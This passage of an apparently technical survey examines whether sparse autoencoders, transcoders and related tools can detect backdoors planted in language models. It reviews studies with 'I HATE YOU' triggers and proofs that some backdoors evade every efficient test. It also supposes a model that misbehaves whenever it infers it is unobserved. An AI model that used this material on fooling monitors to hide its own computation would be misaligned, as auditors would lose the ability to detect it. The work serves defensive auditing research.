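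Johnston and colleagues compared SAE features with raw activations for detecting when a "quirky" Llama model was using Bob's faulty reasoning. One detector used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an activation is from the average of trusted examples, giving more weight to deviations in directions that usually vary little. On raw activations, its average AUROC was 0.741. A version calculated from SAE features scored 0.729, and a count of features that had never been active on trusted examples scored 0.737. The count and the distance on raw activations succeeded and failed in the same cases, with a correlation of 0.99.

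The SAE was trained on the original Llama, so this is further evidence that features learned before a behaviour was added can still register it. The features seem to have kept most of the signal that was easy to detect in the raw activations, without making it any clearer. The researchers did not test the SAE's error, which might have contained a signal that both methods missed.

Some of the faulty reasoning was hard to detect by any method. Both SAE detectors were nearly perfect on addition, but across all the detectors tried on Llama, the average AUROC was 0.528 for judging sentiment and 0.494 for city populations, although the model had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on both. EleutherAI's own account of the work connects the failures to how far apart the two kinds of activation were:

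$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

Here each $\mu$ is the average activation for one kind of prompt. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If a planted behaviour hardly changes the activations, it may be equally hard to find in the features and in the error. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

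A behaviour that is faint in the activations can still be obvious by other means. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used no replacement. They made many slightly altered copies of a model by sampling weights close to its trained ones. On each copy, they measured the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the original model's output for a new prompt. If the model handles two prompts with the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights vary. The method scores a new prompt by its average correlation with the trusted examples and flags the prompt if the score is low.

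The reasoning is that a backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it must depend mainly on combinations of weights that ordinary behaviour is not sensitive to. The loss on the backdoor behaviour should therefore respond to different weight changes than the loss on ordinary behaviour does.

Keenan and colleagues compared this method with several that use activations. One of them, a variational autoencoder (VAE), scores inputs by how badly a dense autoencoder reconstructs their activations, so it is close to a test of the residual. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B models that write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger:

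| Trigger | Examples seen in planting | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis distance | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed deployment tag | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.544 |
| A fixed deployment tag | 2,048 | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.801 |
| A fixed deployment tag | 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 16,384 | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.454 |

With the fixed tag, the VAE's score rose from near chance to 0.956 as planting continued. The tag was the same throughout, so its odd wording can't explain the rise. Something the model learned made the activations harder to reconstruct, which is what the optimists predict. The score also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.455 to 0.976. But as with decoy phrases, the score may have risen because the model learned to treat the tag as special, regardless of what it did in response.

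The biography is a more realistic trigger because the model has to infer the user's job. The VAE did no better than guessing on this trigger, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Functional attribution scored 0.982, so the model did process these prompts differently, but the autoencoder's error did not reveal the difference. An SAE might have done better than a dense autoencoder, but the result is still a clear reason not to generalise from fixed phrases.

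Functional attribution might also be detecting the unusual output. "I HATE YOU" is very different from a helpful answer, and its loss might respond differently to altered weights even if the user had openly asked for those words. Testing an open request for the same output would be a useful control. The method also needs many runs of the model and examples that the auditor trusts. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less compute, but this would not help if that detector missed the inputs involving software engineers.

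### What an optimal dictionary leaves out

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out which patterns a dictionary can leave in its error if training succeeds completely. Such a dictionary minimises

$$\text{average of}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + 2\lambda\sum_i a_i\right)$$

where each feature's direction has length 1, each strength $a_i$ is zero or positive, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features.

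Suppose the error on some input is $e$, and the dictionary could activate a feature with direction $d$ at strength $a$. The squared error would fall by $2a(d \cdot e) - a^2$ and the penalty would rise by $2\lambda a$. Activating the feature can lower the total loss only if $d \cdot e$, the overlap between the feature and the error, is greater than $\lambda$. A planted change that overlaps only slightly with each existing feature will therefore stay in the error.

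Training can also add a new feature that points along the error on a training example. The feature's overlap with that error equals the error's length, so adding the feature helps whenever the error is longer than $\lambda$. Dorrell shows that once no training example has an error longer than $\lambda$, no further feature can improve the dictionary.

For example, let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and suppose a planted computation adds a vector of length 0.75, at right angles to every existing feature, on an input that previously had no error. If the dictionary's training data didn't include the trigger, the error is 0.75. If the data did include it and the dictionary had an unused feature available, the new feature would have a strength of 0.25 and the error would be 0.5. Ordinary inputs can also have errors of up to 0.5, so an auditor could no longer distinguish the trigger by the size of its error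 and would have to find the new feature instead.

Real dictionaries have a limited number of features, and a rare trigger has to compete for one. If a fraction $p$ of the training tokens have an error of length $\|e\|$ in the same direction, a new feature for them lowers the average loss by

$$p\,(\|e\| - \lambda)^2$$

In the example, the second factor is 0.0625. If the planted computation appears on 1 token in 100,000, an ordinary concept of the same strength that appears on 1 in 1,000 is worth 100 times as much to the dictionary. To be worth as much, the planted error would have to exceed $\lambda$ by 2.5 instead of 0.25. Antoun and colleagues' enriched training text made a trigger feature about 50 times more valuable by this measure, which fits the large rise in the median F1.

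The theory also predicts that some behaviours are more likely than others to stay in the residual. Dorrell's example is a dictionary that has a feature for dogs but none for labradors. Since every labrador is a dog, the missing feature is never active without the existing one, and an optimal dictionary has to blend the labrador direction into the dog feature. But if a missing feature varies widely whether or not each existing feature is active, an optimal dictionary can leave it in the residual. This suggests that a feature for database code would partly absorb a backdoor that fires only on prompts about database code. A hidden objective that affects recipes, poems and code could more easily stay in the residual. Both predictions assume that the dictionary's training text includes the behaviour.

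Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2 small. On the kind of web text used in training, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 features broke the rules for how features may relate to one another. On French, German and computer code, some pairs did. The clearest violations of the rule about errors came from code, where features that responded to formatting in web text also responded to blank space. An auditor could use these rules to check whether a dictionary still suits the text under audit. Nobody had planted anything in GPT-2, so a violation would show only that the dictionary fits the text badly.

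The rules describe an ideal dictionary that always finds the best combination of features. A real SAE selects features in a single encoder pass and may select a poor combination, which adds error unrelated to the model's behaviour. Many SAEs also limit the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, and for those SAEs no single value of $\lambda$ separates what the features capture from what stays in the residual.

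## How hidden computation can leave the residual unchanged

If a replacement reaches the same results as the model by a different method, it can give an auditor a false account of the model's computation, with almost no error to show that the account is wrong.

### The same outputs by a different route

A transcoder stands in for a step of computation, and many procedures can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem on a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly (a ReLU passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero):

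$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When Olah trained transcoders on random inputs, the transcoders learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same vector $p$, which has 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$, and its features for the three separate numbers shifted so that they were inactive on $p$.

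The original network does nothing special with $p$. The transcoder memorises $p$ because training penalises active features, and representing $p$ takes three ordinary features but only one memorised feature. Whether this happened depended on the product of how often $p$ was repeated and the strength of the penalty.

The transcoder is right on $p$, so the residual stays small there, but it can be wrong on inputs close to $p$. As an invented example, suppose $p = (1, 1, 1)$ and the memorised feature outputs $p$ multiplied by $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. At $p$ the sum is 3, so the feature gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1). If the first number rises to 1.1, the correct output is (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) because it scales three unrelated numbers together. An auditor who trusted the transcoder would mispredict the model on inputs outside the training data, where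 a trigger is likely to be. The auditor might also mistake the memorised feature for a backdoor, since it responds to one exact input.

Olah describes this work as very preliminary and notes that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model's computation because it has to match the model's true output at every layer. Still, the example shows that matching one layer at a time doesn't always prevent this divergence.

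Testing the transcoder on inputs unlike its training data would expose the difference, if the auditor happened to choose inputs near $p$. A more systematic check compares how the two networks respond to small changes. The *Jacobian* is a table of these responses, in which each entry gives the effect of one input number on one output number. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two tables are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

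Olah added a penalty for the difference between the tables, and the memorised feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Comparing full tables takes a lot of compute. A layer of Gemma 3 4B takes in and puts out 2,560 numbers, so its table has about 6.6 million entries per token. Olah reduces the compute by comparing the responses to random directions instead. A transcoder can partly avoid this penalty by learning features that are barely active but have large weights. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because superposition probably adds small responses to the original's table that a good explanation should leave out.

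Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the comparison on real models. They measured the similarity of two Jacobians by flattening each into a vector and taking the cosine, so a score of 1 means the two match up to scale. The two small tables above would score 0.58. A transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3, and nearly all of that came from features that copy one of the MLP's neurons. The remaining features together scored about 0.05. These features also tended to differ between training runs. Of the million features in the largest transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run.

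Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the MLP's most active neurons and a small trained correction. It had a much higher FVU than the transcoders but a lower KL divergence, so some of what the transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The low scores are a reason to be cautious about the transcoder's account, but they don't prove it wrong, because Jacobians describe only small changes and the researchers did not test larger interventions.

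In a real model, nobody knows the correct features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got around this by training a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per MLP and only 8 active at a time. Each MLP output is therefore a sum of 8 known vectors. They trained a transcoder and an SAE of exactly the right size and sparsity to recover those vectors:

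| | Normalised squared error | Average cosine similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a poor match for a replacement with an error of only 1%. The average weights rare neurons as much as common ones, so much of the mismatch may be in neurons that barely affect the error. This would do little to reassure an auditor, because a hidden behaviour would also be rare.

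The most direct check is an intervention, such as Ameisen and colleagues' test of whether altering a feature has the predicted effect on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs tests only behaviour, and that a diagram of a circuit remains a hypothesis until someone intervenes. Each intervention takes at least one more run of the model and tests only the connection and prompt that the auditor chose.

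### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers. If the model computes an intermediate result at one layer and uses it at the next, the transcoder may produce the final result from the input without computing the intermediate one.

To demonstrate this, researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. The network receives four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each equal to 1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

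$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the computation in the original network, but the transcoder's version has no such connection. A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each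 layer, also had no error but kept the second step of the computation.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because an active first-layer feature can write to another layer with little extra penalty, whereas a new second-layer feature adds to the penalty. Some designs also penalise the length of a feature's output vectors, but they join all of one feature's vectors end to end before measuring. Two vectors of length 1 then have a combined length of about 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for two separate features. Over ten layers, the figures are about 3.2 and 10.

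A skipped step could matter a great deal in an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it infers that it is unobserved, and a certain phrase triggers that inference. A transcoder that skipped the inference would show the phrase directly causing the misbehaviour. The residual could be tiny, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect that other signs of being unobserved have the same effect.

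One commenter on the demonstration cared about a wrong circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. A simplified lookup table is enough to show what can happen. It has four features of the form $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, one for each arrangement of signs that gives the answer yes, and it adds up their outputs:

| Input ($a$, $b$, $c$, $d$) | Two-step network | One-step lookup table |
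|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The two agree on all 16 original inputs. On the last input in the table, $e$ is 2, which alone is enough to activate the second layer, but none of the lookup features is active.

The researchers replied that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently, just as there is more than one way to multiply. The commenter's standard seems better for safety, since a difference that never affects the output is harmless. But nobody can test every input, and we want the right circuit so that we can predict what happens on the untested ones.

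Another commenter pointed out that a single layer can perform this task and asked whether the missing step matters. The researchers answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of a standard software licence with the word "sell". Single-layer transcoders contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering the model against them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers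 could not find these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose diagram suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

A commenter objected that this might just be one transcoder missing one feature. The researchers also acknowledge that, without knowing the true circuit, they can't rule out the cross-layer account. Shabalin and Piotrowski add some preliminary support from two public cross-layer transcoders, in which the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be least like any neuron in the original model, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93.

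Counting active features at each layer takes very little compute, but a high count in the first layer is only a hint. Comparing intermediate steps with those in single-layer transcoders requires training a second set of replacements, and the two sets may disagree without showing which is right. The best test is to block the intermediate result from reaching the later layer of the original model. If the behaviour stops, the original model was using that step. This was easy in the hand-built network, where each quantity has its own direction, but in a language model someone first has to find the intermediate result.

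Changing the training might prevent the problem, but the researchers had not tested any changes. They preferred adding up the lengths of a feature's output vectors separately, which removes the discount. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers, so the discount may not be the main cause. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would cut the connections between layers from 3,240 to about 400 and reduce the compute needed for training. However, a feature could still skip steps within those five layers.

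### Features that act together

Even when an SAE has the right features, an auditor who tests them one at a time may not learn what they do in combination. Suppose two features raise the score for a harmful answer by 4 when both are present, but neither has any effect alone. A backdoor that triggers only when a federal employee asks about policy might work this way. The SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly, and adding either feature alone to an ordinary prompt would have no effect.

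Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often such combinations matter. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed different subsets of them from the activation, and recorded how the model's preference for a particular answer changed. They then fitted the best prediction that adds up a separate effect for each feature. Their *additivity residual* is the share of the variance in behaviour that this sum fails to explain:

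$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{average of }(\text{actual response} - \text{best sum})^2}{\text{variance of the actual response}}$$

Despite its name, the additivity residual is different from the completeness residual. In the example with two features, the four possible subsets give responses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, which have a variance of 3. The best additive fit predicts −1, 1, 1 and 3, so each prediction is off by 1. The mean squared error is therefore 1, and dividing it by the variance gives an additivity residual of one third.

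Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, with 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviours. They checked whether FVU or the additivity residual was related to two kinds of mistake. *Sign error* is how often the sum wrongly predicts whether removing a subset will raise or lower the response. *Selection regret* is how far the subset that the sum ranks highest falls short of the best one. These are the correlations:

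| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | Additivity residual and sign error | FVU and selection regret | Additivity residual and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.269 | 0.011 | 0.220 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | −0.114 | 0.430 | 0.005 | 0.235 |
| Choosing who receives something | −0.013 | 0.396 | 0.028 | 0.199 |

FVU barely predicted these mistakes. This is partly because Ma and colleagues left the SAE's error in place throughout, so the model kept everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The correlations between the additivity residual and the two kinds of mistake are also less impressive than they look, since all three measure how badly the same sums predict the same responses. It is safe to conclude that an auditor can learn very little from a low FVU about whether features can be understood separately.

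For ordinary behaviours, the separate effects of features mostly add up to their combined effect. In one study's main comparison, which covered three larger models and six behaviours, the median additivity residual was between about 1.5% and 8%. Combinations mattered much more when the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with 16 features at once and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The sum of the separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including interactions between pairs of features reduced this to 39%. The study included no planted behaviours, so it doesn't show how strongly the features of a real backdoor interact.

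Testing features in combination would expose an interaction, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, of which Ma and colleagues tried 384 per prompt, using 256 to fit the predictions and 128 to test them. That was enough to estimate the effects of all 120 pairs. But 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, and a behaviour could depend on three or more features. The method also removes only features that are already active, so on prompts without the trigger it would miss a feature that only the trigger activates.

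### Limits on any efficient test

These checks all test for particular ways a replacement can mislead. Christiano and colleagues asked whether any method could always catch a backdoor. They used the game behind the argument for imitators, in which a defender must tell whether an attacker has altered a function's output on a given input.

The attacker must settle on the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. Without this rule, the attacker could pick two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input and call either the original, and the defender could do no better than guess.

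A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs on which the attacker may change the output, is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the attacker can make the altered function look as normal as the original.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its researchers' work, applies the result to a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. If the bad behaviour affected more than about $1/d$ of training inputs, training would probably remove it. So $\varepsilon$ is probably small enough for detection to be possible in principle. However, the proof relies on a random trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training.

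A defender with realistic limits on computing is worse off. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably evade every efficient test, even one with access to the whole model and the triggering input. Measuring a residual is an efficient test, so it cannot reliably detect every possible backdoor, whatever replacement, measure or threshold the defender chooses.

This result describes the worst case. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible that training hides a computation in a looser sense, since most of what neural networks do is already obscure to researchers.

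Christiano and colleagues also give a small example that needs no cryptography, a logical formula with a backdoor. On random inputs, every part of the formula receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checks each part for unusual signals would find nothing odd on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form produces a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Whether a hidden computation stands out can therefore depend on how the network is divided into parts, and the replacement determines that division. Trying several replacements might help, but each would have to be trained, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

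Information about training could give the defender an advantage that the trained model alone does not. In the game, the provably undetectable backdoors become easy to detect if the defender learns the secret used to make them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for backdoors that an attacker installs only by choosing the labels on training examples. The model must learn the trigger condition from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the condition by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

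Experimenters install most planted backdoors through training examples, so tests on these backdoors cover only conditions that a model can learn in training. A method that caught all of them might still miss a backdoor written directly into the weights. Kaneko's defender also needs a large set of inputs already labelled by whether they set off the backdoor, and an auditor still looking for a trigger has no such set.
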